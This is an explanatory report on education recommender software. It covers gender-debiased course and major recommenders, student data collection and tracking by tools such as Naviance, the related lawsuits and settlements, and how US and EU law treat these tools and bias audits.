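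Wang and colleagues attribute the result partly to the students' own bias. Men gave an average score of 0.467 to majors they considered male-dominated and 0.145 to those they considered female-dominated. Women's scores differed little between the two groups. Most students had said that gender stereotypes in career choice were undesirable. The researchers conclude that a fair algorithm may not be enough, because students can reject its advice for the same reasons that made the data biased.

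This may well be true, but it explains little of the 0.09 gap between the versions. A quarter of the debiased suggestions were majors that the student associated with the other gender, compared with 15 per cent of the gender-aware ones. Such majors scored about 0.12 lower than the rest, so raising their share by 10 percentage points would lower the average by only about 0.01.

A change to the software might explain more. The researchers also removed the term that favours popular majors from the debiased version, so it may have suggested more obscure ones. Krause, Göritz and Gratz (2025) point out this flaw in *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations*. They add that the debiased version learned from both genders' data, and that having more data could account for its better accuracy.

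### A second test in German

Krause and colleagues repeated the experiment with two versions that differed only in the correction. They also scored several correction methods on how closely their changes to the rankings matched actual gender differences in course choices, with 1 as a perfect match. The Maryland method scored 0.35. Their own method, which learns how much each gender favours each course and leaves that out of the ranking, scored 0.91, though they devised the scale themselves.

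The analysis covered 762 German-speaking adults. Each made ten choices among adult-education courses and then rated five recommended ones. Participants again preferred the uncorrected recommendations on average, but this time the preference came from women. Men slightly preferred the corrected ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

This is almost the reverse of Maryland, where men avoided majors associated with the other gender. One possible reason is that women made up 74 per cent of the people in the German training data, so the uncorrected software may have worked better for them. Another is that the courses were mostly unrelated to careers, and a man who would not consider a nursing degree might still take yoga.

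The two studies' findings on explanations also differ. When Wang and colleagues surveyed 20 of their participants again, the students rated an explanation of bias and fairness as the feature most likely to make them accept debiased advice. Krause and colleagues gave half of their participants a short explanation of gender bias, and it made no significant difference to the participants' ratings.

Both experiments measured what people said about a list of suggestions, and neither tracked whether anyone took a suggested course. People will usually rate a recommender that fits their existing tastes higher than one that deliberately departs from them, even if the second would serve some of them better in the long run.

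### SAIL-Y

In *SAIL-Y*, Delahoz-Domínguez and Hijón-Neira (2025) describe a recommender that goes beyond removing bias by deliberately suggesting more STEM degrees to women. They built it from the records of more than 300,000 Colombian students who took the national school-leaving exam between 2010 and 2021.

The software first adds extra copies of the records of women who chose STEM. It then finds past students with similar exam results and backgrounds, suggests what they chose, and finally adjusts the scores for family circumstances. The table gives the women's rate of STEM recommendations divided by the men's.

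| Version | Women's STEM rate ÷ men's | Precision (share of the five suggestions that were right) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar students only | 0.71 | 24.3% |
| With extra copies of women in STEM | 1.06 | 25.1% |
| Full SAIL-Y | 1.21 | 26.9% |

Full SAIL-Y's ratio of 1.21 means that if 30 per cent of the suggestions to men were STEM degrees, about 36 per cent of those to women would be. Although it favours women, it would narrowly pass the four-fifths rule, which was written for hiring, because the men's rate is 83 per cent of the women's. The simplest version would fail.

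These numbers need some caution because the paper reports two fairness ratios with identical formulas but different values (the other is 1.13 for full SAIL-Y). The precision figures are also puzzling. If each student chose one degree, at most one of five suggestions could be right, so precision could not exceed 20 per cent.

The researchers tested SAIL-Y only on past records, and no student saw its suggestions. The results show that the software recommends more STEM degrees to women, but not that any woman would choose one.

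The last step could also bring back a different bias, because it raises the score of degrees that students from similar backgrounds have usually entered. In the paper's example, the software first recommends business administration to a rural 17-year-old with excellent mathematics and science results whose parents did not finish high school. The extra copies of records of women in STEM move electronic engineering to the top, and the adjustment for her background then replaces it with biology. The researchers argue that biology is more accessible to her, for instance through scholarships. That may be true, but the software has also moved a talented student away from engineering because few people from families like hers have studied it.

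### Good advice or a push?

Delahoz-Domínguez and Hijón-Neira defend what they call "constructive bias". On this view, the records reflect what women chose when teachers, relatives and employers expected less of them in science, so a neutral recommender would pass those expectations on to the next generation. They see correcting for those expectations as part of giving good advice.

The opposing view is that promoting a field to women because they are women is itself steering, and overrides what they want. Yao and Huang warn that forcing equal rates can make recommendations much worse, because preferences differ by gender. One participant in the Maryland survey objected to hearing about who dominates a field, and wrote, "I only want to know what matches my interests."

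A recommender steers students whether or not it is corrected for fairness, so steering alone is not a reason to reject the correction. Which advice serves a particular student better depends on how settled her plans are.

The objection is strong for a woman who has worked in a hospital, knows what nursing involves and wants to do it. Moving engineering above nursing on her list would replace good evidence about her with a fact about her group. Adding engineering as an extra suggestion would do her very little harm, and it could help if her interest in nursing comes from not knowing the alternatives, as seems to happen with rural students in Ningxia. SAIL-Y can't tell whether a student's interest is informed, because its data cover exam results, region, school and family background but not what a student likes.

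The case for correction is much stronger for a woman with excellent mathematics results and no idea what to study. She has no preference to override, and ordinary software would recommend whatever similar women chose. Still, the reason to show her engineering is her mathematics results, not her gender. In the invented example, equalising the rates reached only 3 of the 14 women whom the recommender had missed, because it chose women at random. Software that looked for strong mathematics results among students with no declared interest would probably find more of them, along with some of the 8 men. It could also suggest nursing to men whose records suit it. This rule would treat similar men and women alike and still widen the options women see.

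The existing experiments provide little evidence about undecided students. According to *Do Humans Prefer Debiased AI Algorithms?*, the earlier conference paper on the Maryland experiment, only 18.3 per cent of the participants (about 37 people, split between two versions) were open to suggestions about their major. Most of the students who preferred the gendered advice had already made up their minds. The researchers would like to repeat the study with people who have not yet chosen a major, such as high-school students, but would first need ethics approval to recruit minors.

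## What student data do these tools use, and what protects it?

The Maryland researchers could correct their recommender for gender only because their Facebook data included each user's gender. Most guidance tools instead use records that schools and universities already keep. But some companies have used these records for other purposes, and the law does little to protect students who get advice directly from software.

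### What goes into each tool

| Tool | Typical data |
|---|---|
| Course planners and recommenders | Transcripts, the order of courses, grades, searches and clicks |
| Risk scores | Grades, credits, major, rank within the major, and at some universities race |
| Admission forecasts | Exam scores, school grades, and other applicants' scores and ranked lists |
| Course placement | Test scores, high-school grades, years since leaving school, type of diploma |
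| College-search software | Grades, test scores, colleges viewed, applications and their results, survey answers |
| Chatbots | Whatever the student types, which can include a budget or a family argument |

Several of these tools use data about students' families. New York City's admission forecasts depend partly on family income, and SAIL-Y adjusts its suggestions for parents' education.

Naviance collects much more than grades from some children. The Markup found in the Pittsburgh district's curriculum plan that pupils completed at least two Naviance lessons or surveys a year, starting in third grade. One prompt read, "I like to lead and persuade people and sell things and ideas." Some students elsewhere took such a survey once in middle school and could never change their answers, although Naviance encouraged them to use the results to set career goals and plan courses. Ann Arbor's schools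 used the platform to ask students how they planned to pay for college.

### Inferring what students never said

Software can also infer things a student has not disclosed. Her county and school suggest her ethnicity, and in Italian the ending of one word reveals her gender. A risk score is also an inference, a forecast of failure added to her record that she may never see.

*From Selfies to Futures* describes an extreme case, a pilot in the United Arab Emirates that based career advice on teenagers' Instagram accounts. The researchers collected data from the accounts of 30 high-school students, including follower counts, likes, comments, and the colours and textures of their pictures. A model used these data to predict each student's personality, and a second program matched the personality to university majors. Follower counts and other measures of activity predicted personality better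 than the pictures did.

The researchers report 97 per cent accuracy for personality, and a 90 per cent match between the recommended majors and students' preferences in a standard questionnaire. If the second figure means 27 of the 30 students, the true rate could be between about 73 and 98 per cent. The match also weakens the case for the method, because a tool that reproduces students' questionnaire answers adds little to the questionnaire.

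The students had consented, and the researchers used no private content. But anyone could run similar software on a public account without asking its owner. A college could then estimate how anxious or conscientious an applicant is, and she would have no chance to correct the estimate.

### Records that travel

Another worry is that data collected for one purpose will be used for another. In August 2023 a Chicago student known as Q.J. brought a class action over tracking software inside Naviance. According to K-12 Dive, the suit accused PowerSchool and Hobsons, Naviance's previous owner, of helping the analytics company Heap and others intercept students' communications without consent. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *PowerSchool/Naviance court settlement* (2026) lists what the software allegedly sent to Heap, Google and Microsoft, including names, ID numbers, photographs, survey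 answers and messages to teachers.

The companies and Chicago's Board of Education agreed in February 2026 to pay $17.25 million to settle. More than 10 million people are eligible, so if all claimed, each would get less than $2 before legal costs. The defendants deny breaking the law, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly-area students may be eligible for part of $17.25 million Naviance settlement* (2026). The other terms, listed on the PowerSchool Naviance settlement website, may matter more than the money. PowerSchool must tell students which outside companies' tracking tools Naviance contains, and once the judgment is final it must instruct Heap, Google, Microsoft and Hotjar to delete the data. The court scheduled its final hearing for 19 August 2026.

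Government Technology reported that Chicago required students to use Naviance for graduation planning, so they could not avoid its tracking by using another tool. Students can hardly avoid the College Board's website either. Consumer Reports found that when students registered for the SAT or looked up colleges there, the site sent details of their activity to at least seven technology companies that profit from advertising. The Markup's *Facebook Watches Teens Online as They Prep for College* (2023) reports that dozens of popular education websites had Facebook's tracking code, which collects data even on people without a Facebook account.

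Hackers can also steal student data. They broke into PowerSchool's systems in December 2024, and more than fifty class actions followed. The plaintiffs include students, parents and teachers. *In re PowerSchool Holdings Customer Security Breach Litigation*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of their law firms, describes identity theft and fraudulent spending. On 18 March 2026 a federal judge in California allowed key claims against PowerSchool and its owner, Bain, to go ahead. This litigation is separate from the Naviance settlement.

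Predictive tools make data breaches more harmful because they give institutions and vendors a reason to keep old records. EAB's risk model, for instance, uses ten years of student data, so a breach could harm someone who graduated nine years ago and gets no benefit from the predictions.

### Advice that colleges pay for

Some of the messages that students received in Naviance about colleges that might suit them were also advertisements, which colleges bought from its sister company, Intersect. The Markup obtained contracts from ten universities, and the table shows which students four of them chose to reach.

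| University | Year | Students targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas | 2015 | Only White students, in Kansas, Texas and Minnesota |
| Southern Maine | 2016 | White, Black and Hispanic students in Massachusetts, but only White students in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont |
| Massachusetts Boston | 2016 | White and "other" students in New Jersey and New York, but only White students in Connecticut and New Hampshire |
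| California San Diego | 2021 | "Racial or ethnic minorities" in California who had looked up certain rival universities |

As the San Diego campaign shows, a college can use the same filter to target minority students or exclude them. PowerSchool said that targeting by race had ended in 2019, two years before it bought Naviance. But the San Diego contract dates from after the purchase, and a user manual copyrighted 2020 explained how to choose students with "diversity filters". PowerSchool stood by its statement. The Markup found no evidence that survey answers influenced the targeting.

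The contracts show what colleges bought, but nobody has shown how many students changed where they applied as a result. New Jersey City University's admissions director said that 382 freshmen, more than a third of its 2020 intake, had connected with the university through Naviance, but some of them would have found it anyway. Still, Mulhern found that students were more likely to apply to a college once they could see its scattergram, so visibility in Naviance is probably worth paying for. A student told The Markup that her results were "really weird" and matched neither her grades nor her search. She had no way of knowing that some colleges appeared in them because they had paid.

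### Who is missing from the lists

Colleges also buy students' names, using software that selects students for colleges instead of the other way round. About 87 per cent of universities buy names, according to Washington Monthly, traditionally paying around 50 cents each to the College Board or ACT, the two big testing companies. A university picks filters such as test scores, grades and postcode, then sends brochures to every student who matches.

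Ozan Jaquette and Karina Salazar, who study college recruitment, used public records requests to obtain 414 orders for student names. Fourteen public universities in five states placed these orders with the College Board between 2016 and 2020 and received more than 2.5 million names. The most common combination of filters, used in 99 orders, was class rank, grades, SAT score and postcode.

Lists drawn from the SAT leave out students who never take it, who are disproportionately poor and non-White. Adding filters multiplies the differences between groups. Suppose that 40 per cent of White students and 20 per cent of Black students score above a college's minimum, and that half of those White students but only a fifth of those Black students live in the postcodes it selects. The list will include 20 per cent of White students and 4 per cent of Black students, so a gap of two to one becomes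 five to one. Jaquette and Salazar found that adding filters excluded more Black and Hispanic students at every income level.

Their research shows which students the universities left out, but not what those students would have done if they had received a brochure. It also suggests that universities exclude many of these students without thinking about it. At some universities that bought more than 100,000 names a year, no employee could explain the choice of filters, which often came from a consultant or a predecessor.

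Filters can also widen access. At Arizona State University, Matt Lopez moved most purchases to the PSAT, a preliminary test that more disadvantaged students take, and aimed the filters at parts of Arizona with many rural, low-income, Indigenous, Hispanic and Black residents.

In February 2024 the College Board agreed to pay $750,000 to settle New York State's accusation that it had unlawfully sold students' personal data, according to the official press release reprinted in Ravitch (2024), *New York State Wins $750,000 from College Board for Selling Student Data*. The College Board (2024) replied that the students had opted in, that the service had connected New Yorkers with non-profit colleges and scholarships for more than 50 years, and that it had stopped asking students to opt in during school-day exams in 2022, before the investigation. But New York law requires written consent from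 a parent or an eligible student, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Time to Hit the Books for Student Privacy Compliance* (2024), and a teenager ticking a box during a school exam does not provide a parent's written consent. Inside Higher Ed reports that the settlement also bars the College Board from "monetizing New York students' data" that it collects through school contracts, and from asking test-takers for permission to share it.

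In states with such laws, colleges can now get students' names only if the students later sign in to a website and agree. The lists have shrunk sharply and prices have risen. The laws protect students from unwanted marketing, but they also take a cheap tool away from people like Lopez.

### American law

The main federal law is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), which bars schools and colleges that receive federal education money from disclosing identifiable student records without written consent. Parents give that consent until the student turns 18 or starts college. After that, the student does.

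Schools mostly share records with guidance software companies under an exception for "school officials" with a legitimate educational interest in the records. A company can count as a school official if it does a job the school would otherwise give to its own staff and the school directly controls how it uses and keeps the records. The company may use them only for the purpose for which the school shared them. A college can therefore send ten years of transcripts to a risk-score vendor without asking the students.

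It is unclear how much control a school has over a large vendor. In the Naviance case, the students' side argued that Chicago had relied on the company's expertise without adequately safeguarding the data. A white paper on the National Education Policy Center's website goes further and calls it false that education-technology companies are legally schools.

FERPA's remedies are also weak. The government's harshest penalty is to withdraw federal funding, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that students cannot sue under FERPA. That probably helps explain why the Naviance suit was about intercepted communications.

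State laws fill some of the gaps. More than two dozen states have tightened the rules on releasing student information, many of them following California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act of 2014 (SOPIPA). SOPIPA applies to companies that knowingly run products designed, marketed and mainly used for school purposes, whether or not they have a contract with a school. It does not cover general-audience products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2016), a think tank. It therefore does little to protect a student who pastes her transcript into an ordinary chatbot. FERPA does not protect her either, because she, not her school, disclosed the record. These laws may apply if a school buys the chatbot and provides it to students.

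Some states' laws address recommenders explicitly. Arkansas allows them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy State Laws*. Arizona restricts what companies may do with pupils' data and permits a recommendation of further content only if no third party's payment influenced it, even in part, according to the Arizona Legislature's *Student data privacy; definitions*. On a plain reading, this would rule out a paid college message presented as a good match. Other states could copy this simple rule, but to enforce it a regulator would need to see how a company ranks its suggestions. California's laws also have exceptions, and The Markup's *California Tried to Protect Students' Data. Tech Companies Found Loopholes* (2026) reports that many technology companies benefit from them.

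### When does European law treat advice as a decision?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both chatbots and school software. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions authorised by law, but people generally keep the right to human review.

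Assigning a child to a school by algorithm, without human involvement, is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Suggesting a list of courses normally is not, because the student decides. Risk scores fall in between. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might apply to a university that refused students entry to a major largely because of a risk score, even if an adviser formally approved the refusals.

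The EU's AI Act takes a different approach and lists "high-risk" uses, whose developers must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Four of them are in education:

1. deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions and programmes;
2. evaluating learning outcomes;
3. assessing what level of education someone should receive or can access;
4. detecting cheating in tests.

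Whether a recommender is on this list depends largely on who acts on its output. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) and the examples on its *Education and vocational training* page separate listed from unlisted systems as follows.

| Software | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Assigns pupils to schools by address, capacity and family links | Yes |
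| Recommends to teachers whether a student belongs in a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | Yes |
| Recommends degree programmes to school pupils from the preferences they state | No |
| Suggests next year's courses to students from interests and goals they provide | No |
| Answers general questions about a university's admission rules | No |

Advice to students is therefore mostly off the list, because it only informs their own choice. But under the draft, software that advises staff does not come off the list just because a teacher can override it, so a European version of Wake County's algebra recommendations would be high-risk. New York's placement formula would be too, if such a simple calculation counts as AI under the Act. Tools with a listed use can sometimes avoid being classed as high-risk if they do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never if they profile individuals.

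Some of these tools only partly match the Commission's examples. A university's own course recommender, like Berkeley's, shows its suggestions to students but draws on their transcripts, while the Commission's two examples of exempt recommenders use what students say about themselves. Dashboards that predict dropout resemble the progress-tracking systems that the draft leaves off the list, but an adviser may use one to talk a student out of a major.

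The Commission's distinction also fits the evidence poorly. Warnings changed families' school applications in Chile, and suggestions changed them in Peru, so software can influence where children study without deciding anything. But most recommenders that researchers have tested changed few choices, and heavy duties might deter schools from offering inexpensive help to families who have no other adviser. A duty to disclose paid placement and publish accuracy figures for each group would be lighter than the full list of requirements.

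None of the high-risk duties has started yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The rules for the education list will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards companies need for compliance were late. The guidelines are also still a draft, and their examples could change after the Commission's comment period, which ended on 23 July 2026.

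### Why a bias check needs sensitive data

To protect privacy, the California Attorney General's *Ready for School* advises companies to collect only the student data a school purpose requires and not to keep it indefinitely. But Gándara and colleagues could show that their models underrated Black and Hispanic students only because the survey recorded race. Without that data, the models would have made the same errors, but nobody could have counted them.

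A university can stop its software from using race to calculate a score and still keep race on file to test whether the scores are fair. If it deletes race from its records too, other data that act as proxies for race still influence the predictions, and the university can no longer check for that effect.

Race and ethnicity are among the "special categories" of data that the GDPR protects most strictly, along with health, religion and some others. Gender and family income are not, so a European university can check those gaps under ordinary rules. For the special categories, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act, which allows developers to use them to detect and correct bias, but only under these conditions:

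1. Other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The developer limits reuse and protects the data, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner.
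6. The developer records why it needed the data.

This permission originally covered only developers of high-risk systems. It now also covers organisations that use those systems, and it extends to other AI systems, which would include most course recommenders. The article specifically mentions cases where a system's output feeds back into its later input, as happens when a recommender learns from enrolments that its advice influenced. EU privacy regulators had asked lawmakers to keep such uses strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review.

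Two of the conditions could make it harder to check for bias well. If no other party may see the data, a company cannot simply give its records to independent researchers, who found many of the problems in American software. Developers also need to keep checking because applicants and courses change every year, and a developer that has deleted its data must collect it again to test the next version. For tools outside the high-risk list, the article creates no duty to check, so a company can avoid both the paperwork and the risk of finding bias by never looking for it.

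### Ways to protect data and still check for bias

Auditors of chatbots avoid putting anyone's privacy at risk by testing with invented students. Because invented students never graduate or drop out, these audits can show that two students get different advice, but not whose advice was wrong.

To measure errors for real students, a university can keep sensitive data in a separate audit file. The team that builds the recommender does not see students' race or ethnicity. A different team stores that data under a code for each student, receives the predictions and results under the same code, and reports error rates for whole groups. In the United States, FERPA allows schools to share records without consent for some studies, including those that validate predictive tests, if a written agreement limits how the records are used and requires the researchers to destroy them afterwards. Anyone who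 obtains the codes can join the files again, so the separation depends on protecting the codes.

Students may also decline to give their ethnicity, and those who decline may differ from those who don't. Suppose 100 Black students graduate and 80 of them have stated their ethnicity. The model wrongly predicted failure for 12 of the 80, or 15 per cent, and for 10 of the other 20. The audit can include only the 80, so it will show an error rate of 15 per cent when the true rate is 22 per cent.

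Publishing results only for groups above a minimum size stops readers from identifying individuals, much as Naviance hides charts for colleges with few past applicants. But readers can sometimes work out a withheld count from the total. If a college reports that its model wrongly predicted failure for 60 graduates, of whom 31 were White, 14 Black and 11 Hispanic, anyone can calculate that the remaining group had four. To hide that number, the college must also withhold the total or another group's count.

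This protection hides errors in predictions about small groups. Publishing the figures might not help those groups much, though. If a model wrongly predicts failure for 4 of 20 graduates in a group, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 per cent. Colleges could pool their records to get a more precise estimate, but that would create the kind of large central collection that attracts thieves.

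Letting students opt out respects their wishes most directly, provided they can still use the service. Chicago's students reportedly had no such choice. But opting out also removes data. A recommender that advises a student by finding similar past students will do worse for groups whose members have mostly withdrawn, and the missing records make the problem harder to detect. Requiring students to opt in protects those who never get round to deciding, but it loses far more records, as colleges discovered when the supply of names collapsed. A university could reduce the loss by asking about each use separately. A student might refuse to have her name sold but agree to let the university check whether its software underrates people like her.
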